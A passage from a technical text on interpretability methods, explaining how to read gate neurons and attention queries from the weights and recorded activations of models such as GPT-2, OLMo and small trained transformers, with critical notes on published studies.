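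Neuron 704 separates Commonwealth from American English. The tokens that raise its pre-activation most include "favour", "Labour", "centre" and "London", and those that lower it most include "favor", "color", "Texas" and "baseball". The Commonwealth list also contains word fragments such as "recogn" and "emphas". The American list contains "recognize" and "recognized" as whole tokens, so in GPT-2 the fragment "recogn" seems to occur mainly in British spellings such as "recognise". Fragments can therefore be strong evidence about the kind of text, and an analyst who removed them would lose some of the clearest evidence. The place names and "baseball" suggest that the neuron also responds to topics, so a report on American baseball in British spelling could contain tokens that raise its pre-activation and others that lower it.

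The neuron was inactive on the calibration text, so that text can't be the source of the pattern. Reading gate weights has an advantage here over searching recorded activations, which can reveal only features that occur in the recordings. Other neurons found by reading the weights respond to astronomy, religion and computer code, and at least one more responds to British English.

Gibson checked the approximation by running the model with "the" inserted at each position and recording the true contribution of the six heads. On 1,000 random web texts, the median correlation between the true and approximate contributions was 0.95, and the approximation left a median of 14 per cent of the variance unexplained. The approximation is accurate enough to identify what kind of text drives a neuron.

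The errors are larger for unusual text. Some of the heads give more weight to very common words such as "of" and "the", so their denominators change when those words are more frequent or rarer than usual. When applied to the Bible, the method consistently underestimated the contribution to a neuron for religious text. Computer code has its own typical denominators, so Gibson suggests calibrating on a piece of code when analysing code.

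The check covers only the six heads, not the other six or the direct contribution of the current token, so a large contribution from the six heads doesn't guarantee that the neuron becomes active. It also doesn't test whether GPT-2's predictions depend on these neurons. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) provides independent evidence for one of the heads, describing head 9 as tracking long-range context based on dictionary entries fitted to its output.

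For a gated neuron, the same calculation would give two tables, one for the gate weights and one for the up weights. Rotary position encoding, which GPT-2 lacks but all 12 gated models in Gerstner and Schütze's study use, is an obstacle. With it, a head could attend more to one token than another at some distances and less at others, so a single number per token would not be enough. A preliminary look at Pythia, an older family of rotary models, did not rule this out. For the gates of most current language models, an analyst can calculate the current token's part of the input from the weights, but still has to run text through the model to measure what attention adds.

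## Reading attention queries from the weights of language models

An analyst can read a first-layer gate by listing the tokens that open it. Reading a query also requires the keys, because the query's entries have meaning only when the model matches them with a key. First-layer keys, like first-layer queries, come directly from the token embeddings, so the analyst can calculate the score of every token against every other token and see which tokens each query matches.

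### The score table

Leaving position and normalisation aside, the query of token $a$ is $E_aW_Q$ and the key of token $b$ is $E_bW_K$. All the scores of one head together form the table

$$T = E\,W_QW_K^\top E^\top$$

The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the score when $a$ is the current token and $b$ is an earlier one. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so each head's table has about 2.5 billion entries and would take 10 gigabytes to store. But the entries can all be computed from 50,257 queries and 50,257 keys of 64 numbers each, a total of 6.4 million numbers. The table therefore has rank at most 64, so every row is a weighted sum of the same 64 patterns.

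Singular value decomposition splits this table into query-key pairs, as it does for the patches of a forecasting model:

$$T=\sum_{r=1}^{64}\sigma_r\,u_rv_r^\top$$

Each $u_r$ gives one number to every token as the current token, and each $v_r$ gives one to every token as an earlier token. The singular value $\sigma_r$ is the strength of the pair. The analyst can sort the vocabulary by $u_r$ and by $v_r$ and read the two lists side by side. If speech verbs are at the top of the first list and names are at the top of the second, this component raises the scores from speech verbs to names. It also raises the scores between tokens at the bottom of the two lists, as with two patches that both step down.

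The pairs don't depend on the matrix $A$ that makes raw query coordinates meaningless, because $A$ cancels inside $T$. The calculation also takes little compute. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that one can decompose such a table from its two thin factors without multiplying it out.

A well-defined pair may still be uninterpretable, because the decomposition forces the query-side patterns to be at right angles even though features can overlap. Suppose a head attends from speech verbs to names and from past-tense verbs to dates. "Said" and "replied" belong to both groups, so the two query-side patterns overlap, and the decomposition will return two mixtures that match neither rule.

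### Large components that do nothing

The three imaginary heads below show why starting with the component that has the largest singular value can be a mistake. Each head has a single component, and the scores are already divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

| Head | Scores from "said" to "Mary", "river", "the" | Scores from "stone" to the same tokens | Singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 6.0 |
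| B | 6, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0 | 8.5 |
| C | 6, 6, 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 10.4 |

In head A, "said" gives more than 99 per cent of its attention to "Mary", while "stone" spreads its attention evenly, so the query affects where a token attends. In head B, both tokens attend to "Mary" and the query makes no difference. In head C, the two queries produce very different scores, but each query adds the same amount to every score in its row. This doesn't change the softmax output, so both tokens spread their attention evenly. The component therefore has no effect, even though head C has the largest singular value.

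Subtracting averages separates these cases. Let $\bar q$ and $\bar k$ be the average query and the average key over the vocabulary. Apart from a constant in each row, which softmax ignores, the score is

$$\bar q\cdot(k_b-\bar k)\;+\;(q_a-\bar q)\cdot(k_b-\bar k)$$

The first term is the same for every current token, so it measures how much attention token $b$ attracts in general. Only the second term can support a claim that the query detects something. It is zero in heads B and C, but in head A it is 2, −1 and −1 for "said" and −2, 1 and 1 for "stone". Neither term depends on the choice of coordinates, and the second still has rank at most 64, so for reading queries it is better to decompose that term than $T$. Weighting the tokens by how often they occur also helps, because otherwise tens of thousands of rare tokens will dominate the result.

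Size was also a poor guide to which components mattered in a real model. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied singular value decomposition to the query-key matrices of GPT-2 Small and to its other attention and MLP weights. They then trained a mask to keep as few components as possible while preserving the model's predictions on a given task. In one task, the model should continue texts such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to" with "Jerry". The mask kept about 9 per cent of the components, and accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70. Selecting components by size preserved the model's predictions much less well.

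In one late head, the largest component mainly marked the first token of the text, while the 28th responded to names. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a singular direction need not have a meaningful function. They also decompose $W_QW_K^\top$ without the embeddings, which gives directions along which tokens hardly differ the same weight as those along which they differ a lot. In the first layer, the score table avoids this problem because it includes the embeddings.

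### A transformer that fits on a page

A query with only two entries needs no decomposition. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained a transformer with one layer and one head in which all embeddings, queries, keys and values are two-dimensional vectors. Its vocabulary is the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign, and it reads at most eight tokens at a time. In the training sequences, the token after a plus sign is always the most recent even number, as in 5 3 8 7 + 8. All other tokens are random.

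Training took 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop. For about the first 7,500 steps, the model learned the token frequencies and got about 90 per cent of the answers after a plus sign wrong. By the end, the error was near zero.

Twelve tokens in eight positions give 96 possible queries and 96 possible keys, few enough to plot them all. The eight queries of the plus sign form a narrow line, well apart from the queries of the numbers. They consistently score higher with the keys of even numbers than with those of odd numbers, and higher for later positions than for earlier ones.

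The published equations contain no normalisation, so for a given plus query $q$ the score splits exactly into a part for the earlier token and a part for its position:

$$q\cdot k_j = q\cdot(W_Kx_j)+q\cdot(W_Kp_j)$$

Twenty numbers (12 for tokens and 8 for positions) therefore fully describe this query. Suppose even numbers contribute 30, other tokens contribute 0, and each step to a later position adds 4. In the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, the scores for the final plus sign are then 30, 4, 8, 42, 46, 20, 24 and 28. The 6 scores highest and receives about 94 per cent of the attention.

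In this invented example, the score difference between even and odd numbers must be larger than anything position can add, or a recent 5 could beat an older 6. The query must also give all even numbers almost equal scores. If 4 scored above 6 by more than the advantage of being one position later, the model would pick the older 4 in this sequence. The value vectors therefore have to carry the information about which even number it was.

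Mahajne and Moldwin traced the same sequence through the trained model. The first plus sign scored highest with the 4 at the start, and the last plus sign scored highest with the 6. Adding the attention output to the last plus sign's vector moved that vector into the part of the plane where the output layers predict 6.

The query is a good detector of the plus sign. The researchers could check its sensitivity and selectivity on every input the model can receive, and the trace through the later steps is direct evidence that the model uses the result. Still, they analysed only one trained model, from one random seed, and they say that other seeds might give a different geometry. They also describe the keys of even numbers as lying close to the plus queries, but those distances, unlike the scores, depend on the choice of $A$.

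The query detects only the plus sign. The keys distinguish even numbers from odd ones and recent positions from old ones, so a claim that the query detects recent even numbers would be about the query and the keys together.

### Joining word pieces in GPT-2

Position and normalisation complicate the score table in GPT-2. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* deals with both by splitting each first-layer score into six terms. It absorbs most of the layer normalisation into the weights, which leaves only a division by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the entries in the vector at each position. Let $e_i$ and $p_i$ be the token and position embeddings at position $i$, let $W$ be the product $W_QW_K^\top$, and let $c$ be the constant part of the query multiplied by $W_K^\top$. The score is then

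$$s_{ij}=\frac{e_iWe_j^\top+p_iWp_j^\top+p_iWe_j^\top+e_iWp_j^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}+\frac{c\,e_j^\top+c\,p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

The term $e_iWe_j^\top$ is the score table. The two terms with $c$ don't involve the current token, so they can't be evidence that a query detects anything. The researchers left out one term at a time and measured how much the attention weights changed. The two terms that combine a token with a position contributed less than the rest.

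The researchers wanted to know whether the first layer helps to join words that the tokenizer has split. For a word such as "sapiens", which GPT-2 receives as "sap" and "iens", they took the row of the second piece and ranked all 50,257 possible earlier tokens by their token-token scores. These are some of the results for head 7:

| Current token | Earlier tokens near the top of its row (rank) |
|---|---|
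| "iens" | "sap" (1), "Al" (2) |
| "yo" | "Tok" (1) |
| "Korea" | "North" (1), "South" (3) |
| "Einstein" | "Albert" (1) |
| "chloride" | "aluminum" (1), "copper" (3), "sodium" (7) |

One can get these lists without running the model on any text. They contain names and chemical compounds as well as split words, so the head seems to match tokens that often occur together. A table of rank 64 doesn't have room to store each pair separately, and the row for "chloride" suggests that the head matches groups of tokens. Sodium chloride is table salt, so one would expect "sodium" to rank well above "aluminum" if the head had simply learned frequencies, but it doesn't.

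To test all the rows, the researchers counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a large collection of web text. They measured how well each head's scores separate the tokens that come before a given token from those that don't. For this they used the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Head 7 had the highest average at 0.88, followed by head 11 at 0.81 and head 6 at 0.79. Five of the twelve heads were at 0.55 or below.

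Head 1 reached only 0.40. Its scores are highest when the earlier token is identical to the current one, so it seems to detect repetitions.

The 0.88 is good evidence that head 7 prefers likely neighbours, but it doesn't show that the head specifically joins word pieces, because most neighbouring pairs in ordinary text are separate words, such as "of the". Common tokens also occur before many different tokens, so a head that gave them high scores in every row could reach a high average without matching them to the current token. One test would be to score each token with the row of another token picked at random. If the average stayed near 0.88, the high scores would come from the key rather than from a match with the current token.

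A head that joins word pieces also has to attend to the right position. In GPT-2, the term $c\,p_j^\top$ rises with position for nearly the whole window, which favours recent tokens because the model can't attend to later ones. The term $p_iWp_j^\top$ oscillates but is also high for nearby positions. After softmax, the two terms together put most of the attention on the last few tokens. At position 500 in real texts, the average attention of head 7 closely matched this prediction. Head 1's did not, probably because its token-token scores are much larger.

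The terms that do not depend on the current token also affect attention. In head 7, $c\,e_j^\top$ tends to be higher for rare tokens (rank correlation with token frequency −0.68), so rare tokens attract attention whatever the current token is. The first position in the text also gets unusually high scores, because its position vector has a very large $\sigma$. If the raw score were −40 at every position, and $\sigma$ were 10 at the first position and 1 elsewhere, dividing by $\sigma$ would give a score of −4 at the first position and −40 at all the others. An attention map would then show many different tokens attending strongly to the start of the text for reasons unrelated to their queries.

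It would be hard to name one feature that the queries of head 7 detect, because the head computes a relation between two tokens, roughly "these two tokens belong together", and each current token has its own partners. The queries of "iens" and "chloride" differ, but the queries of any two tokens with different embeddings usually do.

Most words are single tokens and need no joining, so something should turn the process off for them, but the researchers didn't find out what does. They also didn't remove head 7 to see whether later layers depend on it. Still, the result shows one way for a first-layer gate at "iens" to receive information about "sap".

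### When the key does the work

Some attention heads have queries that hardly matter. Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, from different random seeds, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, no MLP and 32 entries per vector, and outputs its answer at the last position. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

With 64 possible tokens, the score table has 64 × 64 entries. Its largest singular value was about 7,800 on average and its second largest was about 13, so a single pair of patterns accounts for almost the whole table. The key pattern rises steadily with the size of the number, while the query pattern is nearly constant, at about 0.124 for every token. A constant pattern would have a value of exactly 1/8, because the squares of its 64 entries must sum to 1.

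The query therefore detects nothing here. Whatever the last number is, raising an earlier number by one raises its scaled score by about 1.24, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. In the sequence 12, 40, 41, 7, the 41 receives 77 per cent of the attention and the 40 receives 23 per cent. Three 40s together would still get less attention than one 41 (47 per cent against 53). The head then copies what it attends to into the output, so the model outputs the largest number.

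This is head B from the imaginary examples, with a dominant component that contains no information about the current token. The strongest component need not pair a query feature with a key feature, and anyone who assumed it must would see a false pattern among the 64 queries.

The queries aren't quite identical. If the average entry is 0.1243, the entries must vary by about 10 per cent around it for their squares to sum to 1. Gross and colleagues also note that attention focuses on large numbers more sharply for some current tokens than for others. But a query that is 10 per cent stronger or weaker still ranks the earlier numbers in the same order.

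Their other tests support this reading. Removing the position part of the scores left accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.93 per cent. Using the full score table, they also proved that the models' accuracy must be at least 70.2 per cent on average. Replacing the table with a simple approximation built on its largest component, and assuming the worst about the remainder, lowered this guarantee only to 67.5 per cent. Both figures are far below the true accuracy because the proofs make worst-case assumptions about other parts of the model, but the small difference between them suggests that the approximation loses little.

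Training made the query nearly constant in that model, but other models have a query that is constant by design. Lin, Li and Yang (2024), in *Self-Attention in Transformer Networks Explains Monkeys' Gaze Pattern in Pac-Man Game*, trained a two-layer transformer to predict which way a monkey playing Pac-Man would turn at a junction. It isn't a language model, but it shows how to read a head with a constant query. The network receives the maze as 224 patches of 2 × 2 tiles. Each patch is a list of 136 zeros and ones that record which of 17 kinds of content are on each of the four tiles in two successive frames (17 × 4 × 2).

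The transformer makes its prediction from an extra token, called the CLS token, whose starting vector $x_{\text{CLS}}$ is learned and is the same for every game. In the first layer, its query is therefore always the same too. Apart from a term for the patch's location, the score of a patch with contents $s$ is

$$x_{\text{CLS}}\,W_QW_K^\top W_{\text{emb}}^\top\,s^\top$$

Everything before $s^\top$ is fixed after training and multiplies out to a list of 136 weights, one for each input. This list is a composite filter like those in forecasting models. Eight of the weights apply to the maze walls and 128 to Pac-Man, the ghosts and the things he can eat.

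In head 1, the weight on Pac-Man is by far the largest. In head 2, the weights are high for pellets, energizers, fruit and frightened ghosts, all of which earn the monkey juice, but not for ghosts in their normal state. Average attention to the rewarding objects also correlates with the size of the reward, which ranges from 3 drops of juice for a cherry to 17 for a melon. A second network, trained on data from another monkey, gave similar results.

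Standard vision transformers normalise each patch vector before attention, but the published formula leaves this out. If the network does normalise, the weights give each score only up to a factor that varies from patch to patch. Also, although the weights show what head 2 responds to, they don't show how much the predicted turns depend on it. Lin and colleagues tested parts of the network by removing objects from its attention, but they measured the effect on attention in the second layer, not on the predicted turns.

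The query of head 2 is the same whether or not there is a melon in the maze, so it can't detect one. The keys of the patches change when a melon appears. Saying that the query "looks for rewards" is harmless as a description of the 136 weights. In the second layer, the CLS token already contains information about the game, so its query can differ from one situation to the next.

### When a query counts as a detector

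A query counts as a detector only if it responds to a feature of the current token by changing which earlier tokens receive attention. An analyst can test this by replacing every token's query with the average query $\bar q$. If the attention weights barely change, the queries detect nothing and any detector is on the key side. The replacement would barely affect the largest-number model, and it would not change the CLS token at all in the first layer of the Pac-Man model.

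If the average query does change the attention weights, the next step is to exchange queries within a group of tokens. Suppose all speech verbs could share one query with little effect on their attention, while giving that query to other tokens changed their attention a lot. The head's queries would then separate speech verbs from other tokens, and one could call them a detector of speech verbs if the rest of the model uses the result. The plus sign in the minimal transformer comes close to this standard, although its group has only one member.

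Head 7 of GPT-2 would probably fail the second exchange for any large group of tokens. Giving "iens" the query of "chloride" would raise the scores of metals and lower the score of "sap". In such a head, only the query-key pair can be called a detector, and it detects a relation between two tokens. The head might still pass for a smaller group, such as the words for salts, which could have nearly the same partners. A single head could then contain many narrow detectors that don't form one feature.

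With rotary position encoding, the table depends on the distance between the two tokens. For tokens $n$ positions apart, it becomes $E\,W_QR_nW_K^\top E^\top$, where $R_n$ is the rotation for that distance. The original table is correct only for $n=0$, when a token attends to itself. Each table still has a rank no higher than the number of entries in a query, so an analyst can decompose them one distance at a time. But a query that separates speech verbs from other tokens when the name is two words back may not do so when the name is fifty words back.

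## What recorded activations show about gates and queries

Weights alone don't show what attention adds to a token in real text, or how far apart two matching tokens usually are. To find out, an analyst can run the model on a large amount of text, or a long series, and record each unit's activations. These recordings reflect every influence on the unit, but the analyst then has to summarise millions of numbers in a few words.

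### From examples to a label

The analyst first records the unit's response at every token, together with the surrounding text. The analyst then sorts the responses, reads the strongest examples and a random sample of the weaker and inactive ones, and writes a label such as "city names". To test the label, a person or language model given only the label predicts where the unit will respond in text not used to write it, and the analyst compares the predictions with the recorded responses.

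Without the random sample, a unit can look more selective than it is. Suppose a gate has a value of about 5 on 200 city names and about 1.5 on 20,000 other tokens. The top 50 examples would all be cities, although cities account for only about 1 per cent of the responses. The weaker responses may also affect the model's output more, since they total 30,000, compared with 1,000 for the cities.

The test can be biased too. An analyst might label a gate "city names" when it responds only to "Paris". A typical test might use the 100 tokens with the strongest responses and 100 random tokens with no response. The label fits all 100 strong responses. If one token in 1,000 is a city name, the random tokens will probably include none, and the label will get a perfect score. In ordinary text, it would also predict a response at every "London" and "Tokyo". If "Paris" makes up 5 per cent of city names,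 95 per cent of the predictions would be wrong.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* acknowledges this problem in its evaluation. Random negative examples rarely resemble the positive ones, so the test favours recall (the share of actual responses that the label predicts) over precision (the share of predicted responses that occur). A better test would include near misses, such as other cities, and responses of every strength. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger helps with the second by showing examples from several ranges of strength, such as the top 0.1 per cent and the bottom 50 per cent.

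Input windows in forecasting models usually overlap, so a single storm in a rainfall series could fill the whole list of top examples, appearing at a slightly different place in the window each time. Taking only one example per event avoids this.

### How often LSTM gates are open

Researchers can also record gates without labelling them and count how often they are open. In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues did this for character-level LSTMs and GRUs trained on *War and Peace* and the source code of the Linux kernel. They called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9, and measured how often each gate was in each state on test text.

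Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so Karpathy and colleagues described their cells as nearly perfect integrators. No forget gate was below 0.1 almost all the time, as it would be in a cell that ignored the past. No output gate stayed open or closed throughout.

The 0.9 threshold is rather loose for a forget gate, because small differences compound. After 100 characters, a cell keeps less than 0.01 per cent of its content if the gate stays at 0.91 and 90 per cent if it stays at 0.999, although both gates count as right-saturated.

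In the second and third layers of the LSTMs, many gates were nearly binary. First-layer gates were between 0.1 and 0.9 much more often. Karpathy and colleagues found this difference in all their models and wrote that they "struggle to explain" it.

The first layer of the GRU had a similar pattern. A GRU computes a candidate state $\tilde h_t$ and mixes it with the old state:

$$h_t=(1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1}+z_t\odot\tilde h_t$$

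Here $z_t$ is the update gate, and a reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the candidate. The first-layer reset gates were almost never above 0.9, and the update gates were rarely below 0.1. Karpathy and colleagues concluded that this layer barely uses its previous state. If so, its gates would be easier to read, because they would depend mostly on the current character. But the two findings don't prove that conclusion, since an update gate of 0.3 isn't saturated and keeps 70 per cent of the old state at each step.

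How often a gate saturates also doesn't show whether it detects a feature. A gate that is always 0.95 is saturated but detects nothing, and one that is 0.7 on every vowel and 0.3 on every consonant separates the two perfectly without ever saturating. The first-layer gates could therefore still be feature detectors. Testing this would require comparing each gate's values across characters and contexts. Karpathy and colleagues made that kind of comparison only for memory cells and found, for example, one that counts down the length of a line.

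### Strong responses from gates that look closed

Gated MLPs need a different kind of record, because the sign of the gate's pre-activation doesn't show whether the neuron is active. SiLU reaches its lowest value, about −0.28, when the pre-activation is −1.28. If the up value is −4, the neuron's activation is about +1.1. A gate pre-activation of 0.45 with an up value of +4 gives about the same activation. An analyst who treated every negative gate as closed would miss the first case. The gate is nearly closed at −6, where an up value of −4 gives an activation of only 0.06.

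Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, present a tool that sorts a neuron's responses by the signs of its gate pre-activation and its up value:

| Gate pre-activation | Up value | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | positive, no upper limit | adds the output weights |
| positive | negative | negative, no lower limit | subtracts them |
| negative | positive | negative, at most 0.28 times the up value in size | subtracts them |
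| negative | negative | positive, at most 0.28 times the up value in size | adds them |

They ran OLMo-7B-0424 on just over 20 million tokens from Dolma, its public training dataset, which took about five days on one GPU. For every neuron, they recorded how often each sign combination occurred. For each combination, they stored the average and the 16 most extreme values of the gate pre-activation, the SiLU value, the up value and the final activation. Each text can appear only once in a list of extreme values. The public website shows a few selected neurons, and users can generate pages for others from the stored data.

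The main example is neuron 9634 in the last of the model's 32 layers. Its output weights point towards "again", while its gate and up weights both point away from "again". In 67.7 per cent of recorded cases, the gate was positive and the up value negative, so the neuron usually subtracts the "again" direction. Gerstner and Schütze had expected the two values to have the same sign most of the time, which would make the activation positive, because the gate and up weights are so similar.

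In that most common case, the next token was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". Gerstner and Schütze found no pattern in either case with a positive up value. The interpretable case had two negative values and made up 17.34 per cent of the total. Its strongest examples often came just before "again" or where that word would fit, such as after "once". The product of two negative numbers is positive, so the neuron adds to the "again" direction when the residual stream already points that way.

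A list of the strongest activations overall would have missed the cases where the gate and up values were both negative. The activation in those cases never exceeded 1.58, and reaching that level required an up value of about −5.7 or lower. With a positive gate, the activation ranged from −5.12 to 3.48.

The formula also suggests that this response is strongest for moderate evidence. If the gate and up values were both $-s$, the activation would be $s^2/(1+e^s)$, which peaks at about 0.48 when $s$ is 2.2 and falls to 0.09 when $s$ is 6. A neuron like this would strengthen "again" when the word is somewhat likely but do little when the evidence for it is very strong.

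The label "again" is still based on very few examples. About 3.5 million cases make up the 17.34 per cent of the 20-million-token corpus, but the tool shows only the 16 strongest by each measure. The problem with top examples therefore remains within each sign combination. The neuron was also hand-picked from the last layer, where the output weights are easiest to relate to the next word. Ablating one sign combination at a time could show whether the model depends on it.

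The stored data also cover neurons that nobody has looked at. Gerstner and Schütze report a strong negative correlation between how often a neuron's gate is positive and the cosine similarity of its up and output weights. Neurons that strengthen the direction they read therefore tend to have positive gates less often. So far they have published recordings for only one model, and the tool doesn't work for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks.

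### Are neurons harder to label than dictionary features?

Under superposition, single neurons should be harder to label than an SAE's dictionary features. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They describe the MLP as a key-value memory, in which each neuron's activation is a key and its output weights are the value. These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention. They also compared transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to predict an MLP's output from its input.

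They ran SAEBench, a set of automatic tests, on five language models. The scores below are from the middle layers of two models with gated MLPs. For the "ten largest" rows, they kept only the ten largest activations at each token and set the rest to zero.

| Model and method | Auto-interpretation | Sparse probing | Absorption (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, SAE | 0.782 | 0.846 | 0.087 |
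| Gemma-2-2B, transcoder | 0.790 | 0.854 | 0.025 |
| Gemma-2-2B, neurons | 0.710 | 0.827 | 0.000 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ten largest | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.000 |
| Gemma-2-2B, random weights | 0.679 | 0.798 | 0.007 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SAE | 0.817 | 0.879 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, neurons | 0.751 | 0.876 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ten largest | 0.807 | 0.832 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random weights | 0.656 | 0.837 | 0.002 |

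The auto-interpretation score uses the labelling procedure described above, in which a language model writes a label and then predicts the responses on held-out text. Sparse probing measures how well a small classifier can predict properties such as sentiment from the activations. Absorption measures how much a method splits one simple concept, such as "words starting with S", across several features.

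Ye and colleagues emphasise that neurons and SAEs score similarly, but the gap looks larger when both are compared with random weights. A Gemma model with random weights scores 0.679 for auto-interpretation. The trained neurons score only 0.031 higher, and the SAE scores 0.103 higher. In Llama the differences are 0.095 and 0.161. In sparse probing, the ten largest activations do slightly worse than random weights in both models. The estimates also have wide error margins (±0.27 for the SAE's auto-interpretation score in Gemma), so they can't establish that the methods are equally good.

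Keeping only the ten largest activations makes neurons score almost as well as SAEs in auto-interpretation. However, those ten explain only 16 per cent of the variance in the MLP's output in Gemma and 24 per cent in Llama. Most of the variance therefore comes from the weaker or negative activations that this leaves out.

Ye and colleagues count a neuron as active when its activation is positive. For the "again" neuron in OLMo, this definition would exclude the most common sign combination and group the readable combination with one that has no clear pattern. Separating the sign combinations might raise the scores of gated neurons, but they didn't test this.

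SAEs did better than neurons at separating properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession. In Gemma they scored 0.170 on this test against 0.041 for neurons, although Ye and colleagues found the test unstable. In another test, the goal was to change one fact about an entity, such as Japan's continent, by editing features. This almost never worked with either method, so a readable label did not guarantee that the unit could control the model's answer.

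In a separate check, one of the researchers judged 50 randomly chosen features per method from Gemma's middle layer, using the ten texts that activated each feature most strongly and without knowing which method it came from. The researcher could not interpret 36 of the 50 neurons or 35 of the 50 SAE features. Transcoders did better, with 23 uninterpretable features, but many of their interpretable features only tracked surface patterns such as a particular word. On this evidence, neurons are about as interpretable as SAE features mainly because most of both are uninterpretable.

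Most neurons also had no close match among the transcoder features. For 41 per cent of the neurons, no feature's output direction had a cosine similarity above 0.3 with the neuron's, and only 5.7 per cent had a match above 0.9. A label for a dictionary feature therefore usually can't serve as a label for a neuron.

All these scores are for the neuron's final activation. The main comparison did not examine the gate alone or the first layer. First-layer neurons might be easier to label, but these numbers don't show that.

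### What an attention map leaves out

The most common recording of attention is the attention map, a grid with a row for each current position and a column for each position it can read. The map shows where attention goes but not which property of the query or key directed it there, and very different matches can produce the same map.

A transformer trained on solar wind data shows how this can mislead. In *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions with Interpretable Deep Learning*, Mayank, Yogesh and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer model to find places where a fast stream runs into a slower one. Each input covers six days in 864 time steps. On a representative test sample, first-layer attention was spread over many time steps, but nearly all second-layer attention went to steps 400 to 500, around the boundary between the two streams, regardless of the query's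 position.

Mayank and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model bases its decisions on the physically relevant part of the data. But the band looks roughly the same in every row, which is evidence against the queries as detectors. The keys may not detect the event either. The researchers cut every window to run from three days before the boundary to three days after it, so the boundary is always near step 432. Because the model has a learned vector for each position, it could have produced the same band by learning to attend to the middle of the window. Shifting each window by a random amount would show whether the band follows the boundary or stays in the middle.

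### Contrasting matching and non-matching keys

To find out which feature a query and key have in common, one can compare keys that match the query with keys that don't. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, turn this idea into a calculation. For a chosen feature, they collect many queries $q$, keys $k^+$ that share the feature's value with the query, and keys $k^-$ that don't. They average the products of query and key entries in both groups and subtract:

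$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\big[q^\top k^+\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[q^\top k^-\big]$$

With queries and keys written as rows, each product is a square matrix. If the two groups differ only in the chosen feature, everything else cancels in $\Delta C$. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the query and key directions that carry the feature. The number of directions needed to account for 99 per cent of the sum of the squared entries estimates how many dimensions the feature takes up.

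Lee and colleagues first tested the method on an attention head with known features. Each of 16 positions had two hidden codes and a label, and a final vector contained the codes of one position. The head had to find that position and return its label. When the two codes together needed fewer dimensions than the head's queries had, the method correctly recovered the size of each code. When they needed more, the head stored them in superposition and the method failed to separate them.

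In Llama 3.1-8B, they looked at heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list, such as the fruits. They built $\Delta C$ for each of five categories from 2,000 prompts, and each had a single dimension. They then swapped the category part of the keys of two items, such as a fruit and an animal. Much of the attention moved from one item to the other, far more than when they swapped a random part of the same size. Some attention didn't move, so the head also uses features that the method didn't find.

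The single dimension is less informative than it seems. Take a fixed query $q=(1,2)$ with an average matching key of $(3,1)$ and an average non-matching key of $(0,1)$. Then

$$\Delta C=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\6&2\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\6&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This table always has one dimension, because it is the product of one query and one difference between keys. The key direction, $(1,0)$, correctly leaves out the entry that both keys share. The query direction is the whole query, $(1,2)$, although its second entry contributes nothing to the difference in scores. If all the prompts in a group ask for fruit and their queries vary independently of the keys, the method likewise isolates the feature on the key side but not on the query side.

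The swaps also changed only keys. They are good evidence that the keys carry the category, and the researchers' plots show that queries and keys of the same category align. But nobody directly tested whether queries act as detectors by changing the category part of the query and checking whether attention moved to another group of items.

A second experiment used prompts that describe nine objects in nine boxes, followed by a question about which box holds one of them. Lee and colleagues separated the object's identity from its place in the order, two features that a head could use to find the box. Order usually took up two or three dimensions and identity nine or ten. Swapping either part of the keys moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. A first-layer query couldn't do this task because the object's name is in an earlier token.

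Lee and colleagues can also split a single query-key score into parts due to order and identity, plus an unexplained remainder. In their published example, the remainder was visible at many tokens, which is a reason for caution before naming a query after two features. The main limitation is that the method can only test features the analyst has chosen in advance, such as whether a query matches speech verbs with names.

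### Splitting a score into pairs of features

An SAE can supply the candidate features instead. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, first use an SAE to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of dictionary features. The query-key score then splits into one term for each pair of features, plus terms for constants and for the part that the SAE fails to reproduce. If feature $a$ has strength $f_a$ at the current position and feature $b$ has strength $g_b$ at the earlier one, their term is

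$$f_a\,g_b\;\big(d_a\,W_QW_K^\top\,d_b^\top\big)$$

where $d_a$ and $d_b$ are the features' dictionary vectors. Suppose "replied" has the features "speech verb" with strength 2 and "past tense" with strength 1, and "Mary" has the feature "person's name" with strength 3. If the bracket is 0.5 for the first pair and −0.2 for the second, the terms are 3 and −0.6. The analyst can conclude that the match comes from "speech verb" and that the past tense slightly weakens it.

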